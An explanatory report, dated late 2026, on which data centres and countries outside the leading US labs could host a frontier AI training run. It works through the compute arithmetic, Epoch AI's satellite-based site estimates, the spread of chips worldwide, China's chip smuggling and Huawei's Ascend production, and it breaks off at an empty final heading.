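# Who outside the leading US labs could host a frontier AI training run

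## What a frontier training run needs from a cluster

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Companies make these models through training runs, which take weeks or months of almost uninterrupted computation on a very large number of specialised chips. In 2026, a handful of US developers carry out the largest runs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and most of the sites large enough for them are in the United States. Whether anyone else could host such a run matters to governments that want advanced AI of their own. It also matters to anyone who proposes that the leading US labs slow down or stop, because a halt achieves much less if the next run can start in another country.

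A host needs enough chips, links fast enough for them to work as one machine, enough electricity to power them, and the right to dedicate all of it to the run for months.

### What the chips do during a run

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, stored in the chips' memory. Training starts from more or less random values. The chips take in a batch of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and compute the model's prediction for each next token. They compare the predictions with the real text, work backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large run repeats this cycle, with a new batch each time, hundreds of thousands of times or more. This stage, called pre-training, has traditionally used most of the arithmetic. Later stages, called post-training,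 include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the chips adjust the parameters based on the results.

No single chip can hold a frontier model. The largest models of 2026 probably have about 10 trillion parameters, which take up 10,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing the parameters alone would therefore take 125 H100s, and training requires several more numbers for each parameter. Engineers therefore split the model across many chips. Each chip computes its own part and passes the result to the chips that hold the neighbouring parts, many times per training cycle.

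A thousand H100s would need about seventy years for one of the largest runs of 2026. To finish in months, engineers load a copy of the model onto each of many groups of chips and give each copy different text. Keeping the copies identical requires a second kind of exchange, in which the groups average their corrections at the end of each cycle and all apply the same change. In the usual arrangement, no group can start the next batch until the averaged correction arrives, so the slowest chip delays all the others. A broken chip can halt all training until engineers restart the run from a saved copy.

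A training cluster, then, is a set of chips networked so that they can work on one run, and it is worth much more to a would-be host than the same number of chips scattered around a country. Serving a finished model to users, which engineers call inference, makes no such demand: each request occupies only a few chips, and a company can spread the work over many unconnected buildings. (Companies can also join distant sites into one cluster, with difficulty.)

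### Units, and who holds what

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Each operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. In the notation used for such large totals, 1.3e27 means 1.3 times ten to the 27th power, or 13 followed by 26 zeros.

Chips differ in speed, so their computing power is usually compared in H100-equivalents, or H100e. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, calculates a chip's H100e by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second on paper by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion, or about 2e15. An 8-bit operation uses numbers represented by eight binary digits. Using fewer digits reduces precision but increases speed, and going from 16 bits to 8 doubles an H100's peak speed. A newer Nvidia chip, the GB200 of the Blackwell generation,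 counts for about 2.5 H100e. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, not the speed of a chip's memory or links, so two clusters with the same H100e can train at quite different speeds.

Training runs achieve far less than their chips' peak performance because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of peak performance a run achieves is called its utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training at two Chinese companies. They chose a lower range than usual because those companies' chip, the H800, matches the H100's peak performance but has worse memory and slower links. They assumed much lower utilisation still for reinforcement learning, because the chips spend most of that stage generating the model's attempts.

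IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead make a facility's total power 20 to 50% higher. Announcements often quote the total, so a "one-gigawatt" site may have 700 or 800 megawatts (MW) of IT power.

An AI data centre is one building, or several close together, that holds AI chips. As a rule of thumb, Epoch counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. A data centre's H100e figure is therefore an upper limit on the size of the training cluster inside it. Part of the site may also be serving users or rented to another company.

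That last possibility is common, so we need to distinguish the chip owner, which has bought the hardware, from the operator, which runs the site, and the tenant, which has the right to use the computing power. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest AI data centre known, SpaceXAI owns the chips and shares them with two tenants, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). At Stargate Abilene in Texas, the cloud company Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Virtually all the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic belongs to their cloud partners. If either lab stopped training, its partners would still own those chips and could look for another tenant.

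### The hosting formula

With these quantities the number of chips follows from one division:

**chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)**

A fair baseline for comparing sites is 8-bit arithmetic, 30% utilisation and a 100-day run. One H100e then delivers 1.979e15 × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 5.1e21 FLOP. A current-scale run of 1.3e27 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest run of 2026, needs about 250,000 H100e. A next-generation run of 2e28 FLOP, the size to expect around 2028, needs about 3.9 million.

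None of the three assumptions is a law of nature, and the answer moves a good deal with each.

| Assumptions | Current-scale run (1.3e27 FLOP) | Next-generation run (2e28 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 8-bit, 30% utilisation, 100 days | 250,000 H100e | 3.9 million H100e |
| 200 days | 127,000 | 1.9 million |
| 40% utilisation | 190,000 | 2.9 million |
| 15% utilisation | 510,000 | 7.8 million |
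| 16-bit arithmetic | 510,000 | 7.8 million |
| 40% utilisation and 200 days | 95,000 | 1.5 million |

The bottom row describes a patient host with excellent engineers, which would need well under half the baseline number of chips. The rows at 15% and 16 bits describe a host with weak links between its chips, or one whose engineers cannot yet keep training stable at low precision. Such hosts exist. Denain and Wu examined models from two Chinese companies and treated only one model as an 8-bit run, because it was the only one whose developer had said it was.

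Training runs also have a practical time limit. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than roughly nine months make little economic sense. Chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later on better hardware overtakes one who started earlier and kept going. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range of 6 to 14 months, and it assumes the developer is in a race. If the leading labs had stopped, a host elsewhere might face no such rival and could continue a run for a year.

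The power a run needs depends on the number of chips and, almost as much, on their generation. Colossus 2's first block of GB200 chips, totaling 278,000 H100e, had an estimated 239 MW of IT power. At that ratio, a current-scale run needs a little under 220 MW and a next-generation run about 3.4 gigawatts (GW). Chips in 2028 should be more efficient. Epoch projects that Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana would fit 3.7 million H100e into about 1.6 GW, which implies roughly 1.7 GW for the next-generation run. A host who can get only older or less efficient chips would need more electricity for the same run.

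Denain and Wu use a similar formula to estimate cost. They divide the FLOP by peak throughput and utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiply by an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On the baseline assumptions, a current-scale run takes about 600 million H100-hours and costs $0.9 to $1.8 billion. That figure is optimistic for a newcomer because it assumes a cluster of the right size is available to rent. Building one requires far more capital. Epoch estimated that Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by August 2026, when it held about 1.1 million H100e.

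### Where the two run sizes come from

Developers rarely publish the size of their runs any more, so both 1.3e27 and 2e28 FLOP are estimates, taken from an informal forecast on an online forum in 2026. The forecast is based on how much electricity a run could use. A leading AI company had 1 to 2 GW of computing at the end of 2025 and could spare perhaps 300 MW for one pre-training run. That is enough for about 200,000 H100s, which would perform 1.3e27 FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation. (The table's figure of 250,000 is higher mainly because it assumes a more cautious 30% utilisation.) By the end of 2027 the same company might have 10 GW and use 3 GW for one run, which gives the estimate of 2e28 FLOP.

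The forecast also agrees with an estimate based on model size and training data. Training takes roughly six operations per token for every parameter that is active when the model processes that token, so training a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters on 160 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.25e27 operations.

A real run can now be compared with the smaller size. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that the chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell type, so 100,000 of them equal about 250,000 H100e. Epoch's timeline for Abilene shows the site at about that capacity from December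 2025 until at least late March 2026, which would fit a run that used the whole site. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times count, based on Epoch's estimates, of "nearly an octillion" calculations, or just under 1e27. A cluster of that size at 30% utilisation would perform that many in about eleven weeks. The count may well depend on the same chip number, so this checks the arithmetic more than it independently confirms the cluster's size. Still, 250,000 H100e is clearly about the right size for 2026.

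The larger size is much less certain. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e if trends held. On the baseline assumptions, that comes to 1.3e28 FLOP, somewhat below the forum's figure for 2028 and about twice its figure for 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Two years of that growth from Astra's 1e27 FLOP would give a similar figure, 2.5e28 FLOP.

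All of these figures are extrapolations, and developers do not always follow the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model, and that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5. The 2e28 estimate for a "next-generation run" could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction, and the number of chips needed would change proportionally.

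### The largest sites in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, Epoch's estimates for the five biggest AI data centres by computing power, all in the United States, were as follows.

| Site | Chip owner | Computing power | IT power | Share of a next-generation run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,246 MW | 38% |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 26% |
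| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 21% |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | 20% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | 20% |

Older figures for Colossus 2 still circulate because the site keeps growing and Epoch updates its pages at different times. Epoch's August page gave 1.112 million H100e and 946 MW, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, still used 946 MW and so ranked New Carlisle first. Epoch bases its estimates mostly on satellite images of cooling equipment, along with permits and company filings. It expects its figures for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true values about 80% of the time.

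Each of the five could easily host a current-scale run. Colossus 2 would finish 1.3e27 FLOP in 17 days if its tenants left and one network connected all its chips. None could host a next-generation run on the baseline assumptions. Colossus 2 would need about 264 days for 2e28 FLOP, which is about the longest run Epoch considers worthwhile, and Abilene would need more than a year.

The record for computing capacity at a single site rose from about 100,000 H100e in September 2024, shortly after Colossus 1 opened in August, to 300,000 in June 2025 and 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the record has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, but because the sample has only ten record-holders, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. The record for power has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because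 each new generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt.

Epoch expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then projects 3.5 million H100e at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027, and 3.7 million at Hyperion by January 2028. Builders are more likely to miss such dates than to beat them. So even in the United States, the first single site fit for a next-generation run will arrive around the start of 2028 if all goes to plan, and Epoch's earlier projection of a 2.5-million-H100e run by late 2027 now looks early for any one location. No one has such a site today, so the foreign candidates differ in whether they have one under construction and whether they can get the chips to fill it.

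### One run is a small part of a programme

The final training run, which produces the released model, follows long preparation. Developers first test ideas at small and medium scale, generate synthetic training data, and train models they never release. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a long and expensive run.

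This search takes most of the money. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final training runs behind their released models. At OpenAI in 2024, the final runs took 9.6% of about $5 billion. They took 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Comparing spending overstates the gap in FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Even after a generous correction, the final run would still be the smaller part.

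The fleets of the leading labs reflect this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.2 million, and that it had split its computing that year roughly evenly between research and serving users. Anthropic had about 1.2 million. A current-scale run of 250,000 H100e for 100 days would use about 8% of what OpenAI's research half could provide in a year. A country or company with one cluster of 250,000 H100e could therefore host a run like the largest of 2026, but it would fall far short of sustaining a programme like OpenAI's, which has to develop the methods for its next model as well as train the current one.

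How much this hurts a newcomer depends on how much of the search it can skip. A follower can read what the leaders publish, train on the outputs of their models, or benefit from knowing that something is possible. If that saves many experiments, we would expect followers to put a larger share of their computing into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from a single family of video models, and Denain and Wu estimate that the share would be about 12% without them. If the leading labs stopped, followers could still copy what those labs had already worked out, but a run fifteen times larger than any today would raise problems that nobody had solved.

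## How the world's AI computing power is distributed

No government or company publishes a register of the world's AI chips. Outsiders estimate their number and location by finding data centres and working out what is inside them, or by tracing chips from seller to buyer. Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data for their charts of AI clusters, and Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of 86 AI data centres, relies on it entirely, so agreement between such publications is very little evidence that the figures are correct. The research firm SemiAnalysis has its own satellite-based model but sells it to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

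### Counting data centres from above

Epoch AI finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports and social media, then looks for them in satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists the features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Repeated images show when builders clear the land, finish the roofs and install the cooling.

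The cooling equipment is the best clue to a site's size when no document states it. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity limits how much computing a site can run. Epoch's analysts estimate the capacity of each unit from its type, fans and floor area, then calculate:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow in a permit for the site converts to almost exactly the same amount of cooling.

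Epoch then works out which chips that power supports. If the owner hasn't announced them, Epoch assumes that the owner installed whatever it was buying about three months earlier, and divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking.

Epoch expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Judging by product specifications, the cooling model alone could be wrong by a factor of two, but where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so the model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans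 outside.

A wrong guess about a site's chips can distort an estimate of its computing power more than a wrong guess about its electrical power. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, has an estimated 169 MW of IT power. If its chips were as efficient as those in the oldest buildings at Nusajaya, a large Malaysian site, it would hold about 115,000 H100e. But Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* now assumes that Alibaba filled it with H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls and which have only about 15% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed. That gives 32,000 H100e. As recently as June 2026, Epoch AI listed the site at 130,000.

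In November 2025, Epoch AI's data covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the total, and by 3 December the estimate was 46%. The world total is uncertain, so the 90% range for the December estimate is 30% to 79%. Because coverage has grown so quickly, a foreign site that is new to the data may have been running for a year or more.

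Coverage is thinner outside the United States, even though Epoch includes smaller sites abroad to balance its list. US local governments typically put building and air-quality permits online, where analysts can see how many generators or which buildings are planned. Rules elsewhere vary, and without permits analysts struggle to predict what a company will build next. Only three of the 86 sites in September were in China, which Globaia attributes to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. The Federal Reserve likewise treats its figures for China as lower bounds.

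### Following the chips

Counting chips when they are sold includes those in data centers that researchers haven't found. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes a dataset of shipments from the major chip designers and manufacturers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* then divides those chips among buyers, using the sellers' financial reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage of large purchases. Chips can be counted well before they are in use, because Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers them to a server assembler, which still has to build the machines and ship them to the final customer. Installation can take further weeks or months. Sales records also don't show which country the chips end up in.

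Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports estimates of each country's share of the world's AI computing power, based on customs data and domestic production. Customs records can also point to smuggling when two countries report different figures for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

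### Shares by location and by owner

The United States hosts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022, and China hosts about 10%, including the chips it makes. All other countries together host the remaining 18% or so.

Five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

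The 72% and the 71% overlap but cover different sets of chips. SpaceXAI and the cloud company CoreWeave own large US data centres but are not among the five, and the five also own chips abroad. Oracle, for example, owns the chips at Batam in Indonesia, which count towards Indonesia's share by location and Oracle's share by ownership.

Smuggling could explain most of the gap between China's two figures, because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies about 2 million H100e in China, or 10% of the 20.2 million sold worldwide by then, according to Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center*. Without the smuggled chips, China's share falls to between 6 and 7%. However, Epoch's range for smuggled chips is very wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million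 H100e.

Neither count shows who uses the chips. If a Chinese company rents computing power from a foreign cloud company in Malaysia, the chips don't count toward China's share by location or by ownership. US export controls generally permit such rentals, with some restrictions on users and uses, according to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*. At Sines in Portugal, a local developer runs the campus, the British cloud company Nscale owns the chips, and Microsoft uses them. Portugal could cut off the power, but it has no evident right to train a model there.

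Who could host a training run depends mostly on where the machines are if a government is prepared to take over those on its territory. Otherwise, the machines' owner and tenant decide whether to host one.

### The largest known sites outside the United States

National shares do not show whether a country has enough chips in one place. The table below lists the main foreign sites for which Epoch has published estimates and compares each with the 250,000 H100e that a current-scale run needs under the baseline assumptions. Epoch last updated the figures at different times between July and November 2026.

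| Site | Chip owner | H100e now | H100e projected | Enough for a current-scale run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | Unknown | 584,000 | No growth projected | Yes |
| Batam, Indonesia | Oracle | 84,000 | No growth projected | No |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | 81,000 | 104,000 (December 2026); 141,000 (February 2028) | No |
| CoreWeave Norway | CoreWeave | 51,000 | No growth projected | No |
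| Southgate Melbourne, Australia | Firmus | 46,000 | No growth projected | No |
| Zhangbei, China | Alibaba | 32,000 | No growth projected | No |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | 32,000 | 472,000 (third quarter of 2027) | From 2027, if built on time |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 (likely) | 0 | 253,000 (December 2026); 2,021,000 (January 2028) | Just enough once the first phase opens |

Only Nusajaya passes today. It would finish a current-scale run in about 43 days if all its chips were in one training cluster. This estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* infers that the last four buildings are running. They looked mostly complete in April 2026, and Epoch allowed six months to finish them and bring them to full capacity. Those four buildings hold more than half of the site's estimated computing power, but the remaining 282,000 H100e would still pass. An earlier version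 of Epoch AI's *Data centers* ranked Nusajaya fifth in the world by IT power, before Epoch raised its figure for Meta's Prometheus.

Stargate UAE is the only site in the table that might come close to hosting a next-generation run. At its projected size for January 2028, it would need about 193 days to perform 2e28 FLOP, which is within Epoch's nine-month limit. The site is still under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed no working capacity on 18 November 2026, and the latest detailed image of the site was a year old. Epoch estimated the December opening date by comparing the site with a similar one nearby, which was more than a year late.

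Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* projects that the Sines site will have almost fifteen times its current computing power by the third quarter of 2027, enough to complete a current-scale training run in about 54 days.

Power is a poor guide to computing capacity at the smaller sites. Batam has 72 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam*, and Horinger has 170 MW, yet the two have nearly the same number of H100e. Oracle fills Batam with recent Nvidia chips, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei uses its own Ascend 910B and 910C. On the baseline assumptions, either site would take about ten months to complete a current-scale run. In early November, Epoch put Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Epoch raised its figure for Colossus 2 later that month, which lowers the ratio to between 5 and 6%.

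The eight sites in the table together have about 910,000 H100e, less than Stargate Abilene alone. By a rough estimate, they account for a tenth of the computing power outside the United States, and the table covers under 4% of China's. The site-by-site data behind Globaia's *Datacenter buildout* (2026), copied from Epoch in early September, add up to 13.9 million H100e. If that was 44% of the world's total, the world had roughly 32 million, of which about 9 million would be outside the United States, including 3 million in China.

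The rest must be in smaller sites or in large ones that analysts have not identified. Some is certainly in smaller sites, such as a second Malaysian campus that Epoch tracks at Kempas, which had only a small part of its operator's capacity in January 2026. China appears to have enough chips for several clusters of 250,000 H100e, if their owners had combined them. At Horinger's efficiency, such a cluster would need about 525 MW, more than Nusajaya, and would be difficult to hide from satellites. A cluster of smuggled latest-generation Nvidia chips might need less than half that power, and analysts would still have to look in the right place to find either kind. The table is therefore good evidence about what exists in Malaysia or Portugal, but weak evidence that China has nothing larger than Horinger.

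### Planned sites counted as real

Chip makers had delivered only about 15 million H100e of AI computing power worldwide by November 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the United Arab Emirates could not have been running the roughly 23 million H100e that put it second in the world in widely circulated rankings that year. Running that many would also take about 18 GW of IT power at the efficiency Epoch expects from the first phase of Stargate UAE. In late November 2026, all 99 sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers*, most of them in the United States, had a combined 15.7 GW.

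The rankings had counted planned sites as if they already existed. This mistake is easy to make with a public dataset such as Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, an older database of more than 500 working and planned clusters. One column gives each cluster's status, and another gives how likely it is to exist roughly as described. Country totals that aren't filtered on those columns count announced clusters the same as finished ones.

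Counting planned data centres as current capacity would greatly overstate the total, even if the plans are serious. Epoch's newer data centre list includes a future site only if construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely, yet its September figures rise from 13.9 million H100e in operation to 64 million by the end of 2029, more than four times as much. The error would be greatest for countries with ambitious plans and few finished buildings, such as the UAE.

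Ranking countries by planned and working sites combined understates China's share of computing power, because Chinese developers disclose much less about their plans. The Federal Reserve avoided this mistake by charting planned clusters separately, and it left China out of that chart because it had too little information about Chinese projects.

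## The chips China can make, buy or smuggle

Satellite images show only a few large AI sites in China, so the supply of chips is better evidence of what a Chinese host could assemble. Chinese companies make some AI chips, import others under US licences and buy smuggled ones. They also rent chips in other countries, but a foreign government or owner could cut off their access.

### From wafer to finished chip

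Huawei is by far the largest Chinese supplier. Its Ascend chips made up about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e that Chinese companies had produced by around the end of 2025, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Alibaba's chip business, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin made most of the rest.

An AI chip starts as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Huawei designs the dies for its Ascends, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes them on silicon wafers. Another company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by thinning ordinary memory dies, running tiny vertical connections through them and stacking eight or more. A packaging company then mounts the logic dies and the HBM side by side on a base with thousands of short wires, which carry data much faster than a circuit board could. A fault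 at this stage wastes every part in the package.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest part. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, needs eight stacks, and China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only recently begun to produce HBM in quantity. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of these chips.

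Huawei has produced more than that by using up foreign parts. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, and Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in between. In all, Chinese companies acquired about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. In violation of US export controls, Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

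Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026. Its median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, up from 800,000 in 2025. This year's chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents Epoch expects from Nvidia. Within Epoch's uncertainty ranges, that share would be at most 6%.

| Chip | Made in 2026 | Source of memory | Approximate computing power |
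|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 H100e |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The last column multiplies each number by the chip's peak speed, so the total differs slightly from Epoch's. The split is much less certain than the total. The figure for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch inferred the amount of smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue and calls that estimate highly speculative.

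Chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 120,000 H100e, half of what a current-scale run needs. The 950PR provides over 40% of the computing power in Huawei's 2026 output, but Huawei designed it to process users' prompts, a stage of serving a model that needs relatively little memory traffic. In training, it would probably spend more time waiting for data than the other Ascends would. Without the 950PR, Huawei's 2026 output comes to about 490,000 H100e, still enough on paper for nearly two current-scale runs.

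### How the Ascends compare with Nvidia's chips

The newest Ascend has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The figures below come from Epoch and from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

| Chip | Peak arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth | Approximate price | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
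| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 3.3 TB/s | $44,000 at launch | $44,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 8 TB/s | $40,000 | $16,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 TB/s | $26,000 | $34,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 TB/s | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4 TB/s | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |

Memory bandwidth, measured here in terabytes per second (TB/s), is how fast a chip can move data between its memory and its logic. A 950DT offers as much bandwidth per dollar as a B300 but much less arithmetic. The arithmetic gap is wider with 4-bit numbers, which a B300 processes almost seven times as fast.

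These specifications probably overstate the Ascends' performance. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who found that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, rather than the 76% its specifications imply. Huawei's programming software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

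The 950 is slower than the 910C because Huawei shrank its two logic dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each. Epoch thinks the likely reason is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so yield drops exponentially as dies get larger. In Epoch's example, if 70% of phone-sized dies of 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would. At that defect rate, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, against 35% of the 950's. A wafer also fits about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so SMIC would get more than three times as many working dies from each wafer. Together they would provide about twice as much computing power, even though each 950 is slower. SMIC's yields are not public, but Blablová and Rahman cite reports of less than 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC.

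Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. Because export controls deny SMIC the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, it can fit only about half as many transistors per unit area as TSMC. Its next process should improve that by only 20%, so most of the planned fourfold gain must come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which make failures more likely. If Huawei succeeds, the 970 will come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 four years after the B200 came out.

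In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies vertically to fit more transistors into the same area, a design it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend AI chip with this design is due in 2030. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, because both layers of a stack have to work and large dies have far more defects. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, only about 1% of two-layer stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Nvidia is likely to ship stacked logic in 2028, on a much denser process.

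### Whether logic or memory limits output

SemiAnalysis is optimistic about China's supply of logic dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend dies. Huawei is also building its own factories and has set up a company to copy foreign chipmaking tools. They calculated that, with enough HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, almost exactly what a next-generation run needs.

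McGuire is more sceptical. The drop in speed from the 910C to the 950 could mean that SMIC struggles to make good dies in large numbers, and that TSMC made most or even all of the dies in earlier Ascends. In McGuire's high scenario, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but still produces only 4% and then 2% as much computing power as Nvidia.

SemiAnalysis and McGuire disagree about how many good logic dies China can make. If SemiAnalysis is right, Huawei could quickly turn any new supply of HBM into finished chips, whether it came from CXMT, smugglers or a trade deal, while if McGuire is right, Huawei would soon run short of dies. Both agree that memory was scarce, so low output in 2026 fits either view. If Huawei ships more than a million 950s this year, as Epoch estimates, those chips will need over 2 million good dies, most of which Epoch expects SMIC to have made.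 That would rule out the most pessimistic view of SMIC's abilities, though not McGuire's wider argument.

Huawei apparently chose slower memory for half of its chips to get around the memory shortage. This let it make more chips, but those with slower memory are the least useful for a training run. SemiAnalysis was too pessimistic about this workaround. It predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models.

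Epoch projects that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. This already assumes that CXMT expands HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch estimates that smuggling ten times as much HBM as China could supply to Huawei would raise output to 11 million H100e but cost over $40 billion, a scenario it considers implausible. With very rapid growth in Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e a year by 2030.

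China is far from matching the whole US industry, as the comparison with Nvidia shows, but a host needs enough chips for only one run. If China made 1 million H100e a year, it could fill four clusters for current-scale runs each year, but a single cluster for a next-generation run would take almost four years. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, that next-generation cluster would take a third of a year's output or less.

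### What Washington and Beijing allow

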